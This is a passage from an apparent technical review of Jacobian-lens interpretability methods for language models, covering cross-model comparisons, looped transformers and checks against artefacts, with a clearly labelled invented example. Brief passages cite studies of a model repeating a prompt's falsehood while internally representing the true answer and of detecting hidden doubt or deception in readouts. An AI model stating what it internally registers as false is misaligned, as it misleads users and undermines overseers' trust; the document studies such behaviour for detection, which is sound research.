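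"Jacobian Analysis of Large Language Models" also reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians came in complex pairs, and concludes that trained transformers route information through rotations. A complex pair describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking, but the percentage alone is not evidence of learned structure. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

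### Comparing language and vision models

Different models have different widths and coordinates, so we can't compare their Jacobians entry by entry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* instead compares the relations between each model's J-lens vectors. For each model, it subtracts the mean vector from the vectors for 1,456 words and tabulates the cosine similarity of every pair. It then compares the models' tables using debiased centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is about 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for proportional ones.

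The average CKA between language models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Much of the agreement was already present in the unembeddings, which scored 0.64 on their own. Models with trained unembeddings but randomised layers scored 0.57, so the trained layers also contribute to the agreement.

The paper also tests whether a rotation can turn one model's J-lens vectors into another's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, while a general linear map can stretch some directions more than others. The researchers fitted rotations between language models on 6,000 words and used them to transfer vectors for 300 other words. They steered the receiving model with each transferred vector and compared the effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the model's own vector. In late layers, the correlation was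 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map. Rotations fitted to ordinary activations also transferred well, with a correlation of 0.81, so successful transfer by rotation is not unique to J-lens vectors.

The same approach worked to some extent between language and vision models. In one test, the researchers took the difference between a language model's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it, and added it to half of an image in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant only in that half.

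| Model that receives the vector | Measure | Rotated vector | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Names the new object in the changed half | 92% | 100% |
| SDXL, an image generator | Draws the new object | 55% | 89% |
| Image classifiers | Rise in the target class's relative logit | 3.10 | 13.5 |
| Language models, with vectors from classifiers | Rise in the class name's relative logit | 3.11 | 15.7 |

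The classifiers are the most interesting case because they were trained without text. All 437 pairs of classifier and language model showed some transfer in both directions, but the effect was only 20–23% as large as that of the receiver's own vector. About two-thirds of the increase in a class's logit was shared with closely related classes. The rotation achieved about 85% of what the best linear map did, but even the best linear map transferred only a small part of the effect.

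The classifiers never saw the names of their 1,000 classes, but people chose the classes, and the researchers used matching names to fit the rotations. These shared categories may explain some of the agreement. Image models trained without labels did not align with language models on this measure, although their activations did. The evidence therefore supports a partial similarity between models that learn to name or classify things, but not between language models and vision models in general.

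### Looped transformers and the choice of target

A J-lens normally uses the final layer as its target. Wang and Reid found that this can hide information in looped transformers. They studied Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, and Huginn, which runs a core of four layers 16 times. To fit a lens, they treated every run of a layer as a separate layer.

Ouro's lens showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops when its target was the final state. Wang and Reid then fitted a lens for each loop, with the end of that loop as the target. For a riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country, the lens with the nearer target showed "Italy" in the second loop, so the information was already there even though the average Jacobian to the final state did not carry it.

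Part of the reason is that responses from different prompts cancel more when more layers separate the source from the target. The root-mean-square gain of Ouro's average Jacobian fell to between 0.13 and 0.3 beyond one loop, compared with 1 for the identity.

But distance can't be the whole explanation, because a lens for Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, still carried "Italy" across 39 layers. Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid argue that each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to output tokens, which the next loop has to encode again. The average Jacobian does not carry the concept through that conversion.

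Huginn has no such requirement, but each of its lenses worked only for the last one or two runs of the core before its target. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first at runs 2–3 through a lens aimed at run 4, and at runs 14–15 through one aimed at run 16. When Wang and Reid compared layers at the same distance from their targets, the lenses were almost identical. For targets at runs 8 and 12, the cosine similarity was 0.9991, compared with 0.43 when the distances differed by one run.

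Multiplying several short lenses together does not always solve the problem, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. If two successive steps each have a gain of 1 in one context and −1 in another, the combined gain is 1 in both contexts, but multiplying the average gains gives zero. For Ouro, the product of the lenses on either side of a loop boundary closely matched the directly fitted lens, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 1.00. For Huginn, the similarities ranged from 0.25 to 0.84.

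The target also affects how well interventions work. Swapping concepts in all of Ouro's last three loops changed the answer as expected in 38% of trials, compared with 21–29% for swaps in only one loop. In Huginn, swaps just before the final target worked as well as swaps over a longer stretch, though they succeeded in only 13% of trials. These comparisons involve one version of each model, and the models differ in their training as well as their loops.

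When a lens shows nothing at a layer, we should first try a nearer target. The unembedding must still give meaningful results at that target, which is more likely at the end of one of Ouro's loops than at an arbitrary middle layer. We can test a target by choosing a concept known to be present at both the layer and the target, and then checking whether changing the activation along the lens's direction has the expected effect.

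Comparisons between layers should also use similar distances to the target. When Wang and Reid used only four targets for Huginn, concepts seemed to accumulate over successive runs. With a target at the end of every run, the number of concepts levelled off after the first few runs, so the apparent accumulation came from the uneven spacing of the targets.

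## Checking that a pattern is not an artefact

Concepts seemed to accumulate in Huginn, but this pattern disappeared when Wang and Reid spaced their targets evenly. The choice of step size, units, prompts or words to look for can also create a false pattern. The five checks below begin with those that need only a few extra runs of the model. The check on token lists comes last, but researchers should write down the words they expect before looking at any readout.

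| Check | What can go wrong | Result that counts against the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Step size | The model curves away from the first-order prediction | The prediction fails for steps smaller than the differences between real prompts |
| 2. Coordinates | A direction looks strong because of the units | The direction drops far down the ranking after a reasonable rescaling |
| 3. Controls | The method or chance produces the pattern | Untrained weights, random directions or shuffled labels do about as well |
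| 4. Interventions | Later components compensate, or the change opens an unusual pathway | The direction has an effect where replacing the whole activation has none |
| 5. Reading | Someone picks out striking words afterwards | A word list fixed in advance misses its threshold |

### Step size

To find the range in which a Jacobian is useful, we add a direction v to an activation at increasing strengths s and rerun the model each time. We then plot the actual change in the output beside the predicted change, sJv, for both signs of s. If the output is a single logit difference with slope g and second derivative c along v, the actual change is approximately

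gs + ½cs².

The error as a fraction of the prediction is about |cs/(2g)|, which grows in proportion to the step s and reaches 10% at s = 0.2|g/c|. A steep direction can therefore have a shorter linear range than a shallow one if it also curves more.

Attention can make the range very short. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with the one-dimensional values R, −R and 0. The last token's attention score for each token is the product of their values, and the head outputs the weighted average of the three values. At these values, the weights are equal and the output is 0. The output's slope with respect to the last token's value is (2R² + 1)/3.

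| Step in the last token's value | Predicted, R = 1 | Actual, R = 1 | Predicted, R = 10 | Actual, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 6.70 | 5.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 33.50 | 9.92 |

The slope grows with the square of R, but for steps this small a weighted average of the three values can't exceed R. The prediction must therefore fail by the time the step reaches about 1.5/R.

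*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that no finite number K guarantees that the output of dot-product attention changes by at most K times the change in its input. The more spread out the other tokens are, the faster a small change can shift the attention weights, and nothing limits how spread out they can be. A bound does exist if the inputs stay within a fixed range, as they do after the normalisation before each attention step. But according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), this bound grows with sequence length and input size. We also can't work out from a bound on the slope how soon the slope changes, so we have to measure the linear range on the prompts we are studying.

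The actual change in output can also stay small and then jump. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed within large regions and changed sharply at their boundaries. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of MLP gates switched on or off along the way. Untrained models had no such regions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found similar basins along steering directions and report that steering moves activations from one basin to another. A derivative taken inside a basin gives little information about the output once the activation leaves it, so a direction with a small gain may still steer well.

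The step size needed to change an answer also varies between prompts. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) steered the last ten layers along J-lens vectors. They raised the strength from 1% to 50% of the activation's length in steps of one percentage point, trying both signs, and stopped when the answer changed in meaning. On trivia questions, changing Llama 3.1 8B's answer took an average strength of 15% when the answer was correct and 5% when it was incorrect. A single strength for all prompts would therefore change some answers and leave others far from changing, so we should report the spread of linear ranges as well as the median.

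We can judge whether the linear range is long enough by comparing it with how much real prompts differ along the direction. If the prediction is accurate only up to a hundredth of that difference, the derivative can't explain why the model treats the prompts differently. Saturation and token replacement often cause this problem in attribution. Steering usually goes beyond the linear range on purpose, so we have to judge its success by the measured effect rather than the gain.

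### Coordinates

Suppose a layer has the Jacobian diag(2, 1), so it responds twice as strongly to its first input as to its second. If we measure the first input in units four times smaller, any change in it becomes four times as large numerically, so the derivative per unit falls to a quarter. The Jacobian is now diag(0.5, 1), and the layer's response per unit is larger for the second input, although only the units have changed.

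If we replace the input x with Sx for some invertible matrix S, the Jacobian J becomes JS⁻¹. Rotations leave the gains unchanged, but stretching some coordinates more than others changes them. The predicted effect of a change Δ is the same in any units because JS⁻¹(SΔ) = JΔ. The dot product between a J-lens vector and an activation, which determines the token's readout score, also stays the same. However, singular vectors, cosine similarities and the result of removing a component depend on the units.

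Normalisation layers make this a practical problem because they multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale factor, so a Jacobian taken just before the multiplication has different units from one taken just after. This is why, in the exploration of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest directions before the final normalisation had very little effect on the output.

Activations in large models also tend to have a few coordinates with extreme values, which Ostrow and colleagues mention as a reason why activations are far from normally distributed. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are each 1 or −1. The activation's length is about 1,002 with the extreme coordinate and only 64 without it. A steering vector with 10% of the full length would be about 1.6 times as long as the other 4,095 coordinates combined, so this seemingly small step could overwhelm most of the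 information in the activation.

A reasonable alternative is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over ordinary text, so that one unit is a typical variation. If the first input in the small example has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the second has 1, this gives diag(0.5, 1). Both versions are valid, but we measure the response to equal steps in the original units and to typical differences in the rescaled ones. We can also repeat the analysis without the extreme coordinates. If a direction is strong in only one set of units, we should say so when we report it.

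### Controls

Repeating the analysis on an untrained model can show whether a pattern comes from the architecture or the method rather than from training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced this test for image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the resulting saliency maps with the originals. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, such as guided backpropagation, gave maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Those maps could not explain what the model had learned.

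Later studies found the test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images and the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how we randomise the weights.

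A Jacobian passes the original test too easily. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it must change when the weights do. It is more useful to compare the quantity we report, such as the overlap between two layers' directions, in the trained model with its values under reinitialised weights. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) does this for measurements on the Jacobians of MLP blocks. By default, it reinitialises the weights three times and takes the mean plus or minus two standard deviations as the range expected without training. Under a rule set in advance, it uses ten reinitialisations if this range is narrower than the noise in the trained model's measurement. The extra runs are worthwhile because, with the paper's formula, a range based on three runs is on average about 28% too narrow.

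Testing random directions shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. They should have the same length as the direction we are testing, but this is not always enough, because most random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions bear little resemblance to the variation in real activations. The model may barely respond to them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a case where the choice of baseline changed the conclusion. One study found that replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction did more damage than moving it the same distance in a random direction, but a later study with more realistic baselines found that the reconstruction errors were not unusually harmful.

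*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses random directions, differences between random activations, and directions of high variance as baselines. It also rotates the activation towards each direction instead of adding the direction to it, which keeps the activation's length constant. If we chose our direction as the best of 12, we should compare it with the best of 12 baseline directions.

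Shuffled labels test whether a method would find a difference between any two groups of prompts. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, split the unembedding into learned features and used them to predict which sense a word had in a passage, such as the insect or the software fault for "bug". They chose eight features for each sense from training passages. In Qwen3.5-2B, these features gave 89.9% accuracy on new passages, while features chosen with shuffled labels gave 40.8%. The shuffled version has to repeat the whole selection, because selection is the step most likely to find a difference by chance.

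Testing a direction on held-out prompts can also help show that it is not an artefact, provided the prompts are really new. Rewordings of the same question should all go in the set we use to find the direction or all in the set we use to test it. We should also record the sign of each prompt's effect, since opposite effects can cancel in an average.

Fitting on a second corpus can reveal problems that more prompts from the first would miss. He and colleagues fitted J-lenses for Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text and applied both to the same activations. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while two lenses fitted on the same language differed on at most 10%. English words in a readout therefore don't show that the model is thinking in English. The English and Chinese lenses still partly agreed, because in up to 78% of prompts at one layer, the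 same learned feature contributed most to both top tokens, even though the tokens differed.

For directions without words, we can measure how much two fitted subspaces overlap. Saini and colleagues put each fit's k directions in the columns of a matrix and compute

overlap = ‖UᵀŨ‖² / k,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm, U holds the directions from one fit and Ũ those from the other. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and, on average, k divided by the width for random ones. In their image network, fits on separate halves of 100 images overlapped with the full fit by at least 0.935. This is a lenient test because each half also contributed to the full fit. Changing the target from the final output to the next block reduced the overlap to 0.510, so the choice of target mattered much more than the choice of images.

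### Interventions

Ablation, swapping and patching test different claims. Ablating a direction tests whether the model needs it. Swapping two concepts tests whether the answer changes as predicted. Patching copies a value from another prompt and tests whether that value is enough to carry over the difference between the prompts.

A direction can matter even if ablating it has little effect. Suppose a component adds 10 to a logit, and a later backup component adds 8 only when the first is removed. Removing the first component then lowers the logit by only 2. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence that language models have such backup components. We can detect the compensation by holding the later components at their original outputs during the ablation, which makes the logit fall by the full 10. Without this precaution, a small effect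 shows that the model can work without the direction, but not that it normally does.

An ablation with a large effect still needs controls. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) studied 25 cases in which Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the J-lens also showed the true answer. Removing the J-lens direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word, or the direction for the true word did not restore it in any case.

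These controls rule out general damage as the explanation. But the ablation also makes the false word a less likely output, so the model may have just produced its next most likely word. Blocking the false word at the output would test this. Davide and Collovà also removed the direction of a linear probe that identified true statements with 77% accuracy, and this restored no correct answers. They conclude that information can be readable without affecting the output. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because there is no obvious reason why removing information about the truth would restore correct answers.

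Patching can fail in the opposite way and give a convincing effect through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and only the third unit contributes to it. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the x = 5 run even though the third unit is unchanged, because the patch uses the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero.

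They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification, in which the model has to pick the right one of two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train directions for transferring information about the order of the names, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference on average.

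| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% |

Patching along the trained MLP direction had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP had almost none. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that the next weight matrix maps to zero. The gradient direction, which is the one that most shifts the later heads' attention between the two names, is more encouraging for Jacobian analysis. Patching along it had an effect similar to patching the whole residual stream.

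Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that real activations often vary in ways that the next matrix ignores, so even a good direction may have a part with no effect. They apply the second test to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and find that the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 once the ineffective part is removed.

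After their calculation, the remaining part has a length below 1. If we rescale it, as an ordinary patch requires, the output is 5 again. The suspicious direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because the network has only one output and the effective part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1). The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so comparing the patch with the whole activation is more informative.

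Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the MLP direction changed the model's actual choice in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the choice by itself. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A dormant pathway is really present in the network and may be useful for controlling it, but it does not explain how the model produces its ordinary answers.

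Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, generalize the comparison with the whole activation. If the difference between two activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole difference. For example, if the gradient is (3, −1) and the activations differ by (1, 1), the parts along the two axes have effects of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

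Training a direction to have a large effect tends to select one with a larger effect than the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to reverse the sentiment of film reviews had three times the effect of replacing the whole final state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, the excess mostly disappeared. The successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Choosing the singular vector with the largest gain also selects for a large effect, so we should compare the effects of Jacobian directions with that of replacing the whole state. The Claude experiments also held the J-space coordinates constant as a control, but this kept the original concept in place.

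### Reading token lists

A readout has so many entries that meaningful words can appear by chance. With 40 layers, 50 positions and the top ten tokens at each, one prompt gives 20,000 entries. Suppose 20 words would count as signs of deception, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If every entry were random, we would still expect those words to appear four times. Anyone who looks through the entries first and then decides which words matter will find even more matches.

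To avoid this, we should fix the words, layers, positions and threshold before we look. Donnelly and colleagues chose their layers without using their labels, by mapping the depth range identified in the Claude study onto their own model. They also tried word lists of several sizes, which shows how much a result depends on the list. Any words we take from the model's own reasoning should come from prompts that we don't use in the test.

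Finding no words from a list related to a concept is informative only if the list can detect the concept when it is present. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted words related to falsity in J-lens readouts to check whether trained models privately doubted false statements. In the original model, the count rose well above its baseline when the prompt contained a false statement, so the list could detect doubt. The count did not rise this way in the model trained to accept statements in the prompt. However, the lens came from the original model, and training may have changed how the model represents doubt, so the lens could have missed it.

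Running more tests also makes a false positive more likely. If we test twelve unrelated categories with a 5% chance of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one is 46%. Davide and Collovà used the J-lens to compare risky prompts with safe ones in twelve categories, and after correcting for the number of tests they found a clear difference in only two. When a judgement can't be reduced to a word count, the judges should not know which condition they are judging. Davide and Collovà had two people assess the model's answers this way, and their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same procedure would work for token lists if we mixed in lists from random directions.

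### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented to show how the checks work together. Before computing anything, a researcher writes down 20 medical words and decides that a direction counts as medical if its top 20 tokens include at least three of these words. She also sets aside 200 prompts, half of them medical, and decides to accept first-order predictions with an error of up to 10%.

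She then computes an average Jacobian, looks through its 12 strongest singular vectors at layer 16, and picks the second, d. The tokens associated with d look medical at first glance, and adding d makes the model more likely to complete "You should talk to your" with "doctor" than with "friend", so she suspects that d represents medical topics.

**Step size.** She measures the change in the logit difference between "doctor" and "friend".

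| Step along d | Predicted change | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 7% |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.55 | 14% |
| 16 | 4.80 | 2.20 | 54% |

Medical prompts differ from the others by an average of 6 units along d, just outside the acceptable range, so she uses the measured effect of 1.55 from here on.

When she divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the singular vector closest to d falls from second place to fifth. The direction is still among the strongest, but its exact rank means little because it depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

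Fitting d separately on two halves of the prompts gives two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.94. In ten models with random weights, the top directions are just as stable, with similarities of 0.91 to 0.97, so the stability is not evidence of learning. But none of the directions from the random models changes the logit difference by more than 0.1.

Next, she draws 199 batches of 12 differences between random activations, scales each difference to 6 units, and keeps the most effective one in each batch. Four of these have at least as large an effect as d, which makes 5 in 200, or 2.5%, counting d itself. On the prompts she set aside, the component along d identifies medical texts with 88% accuracy, compared with 41% to 59% for shuffled labels. Adding d to the non-medical prompts in this set has an effect of 1.4. With a Jacobian fitted on conversations instead of web pages, the closest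 direction has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with d and an effect of 1.3.

**Interventions.** Removing d from medical prompts lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, but by 1.2 when she holds later attention heads at their original outputs, so those heads were compensating. Copying the component along d from medical prompts into matched non-medical ones raises the difference by 1.4, while copying the whole activation raises it by 3.0. The direction accounts for a little under half of the effect of the whole activation, so there is no sign that it produces more than the whole activation does.

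Only two of the 20 medical words, "dose" and "clinic", are among the top 20 tokens, so d misses the threshold. The other tokens include "consult", "lawyer" and "advice", which suggests that d may concern professional advice in general. She got this idea from the list, so she can't use the list to confirm it and instead tests d on 100 new prompts about legal problems. Adding d raises "lawyer" over "friend" by 1.2, while the most effective of 12 random differences raises it by 0.4. She drops the medical label and reports that d makes the model more likely to recommend a professional, along with the evidence that the model can often recommend one without d.
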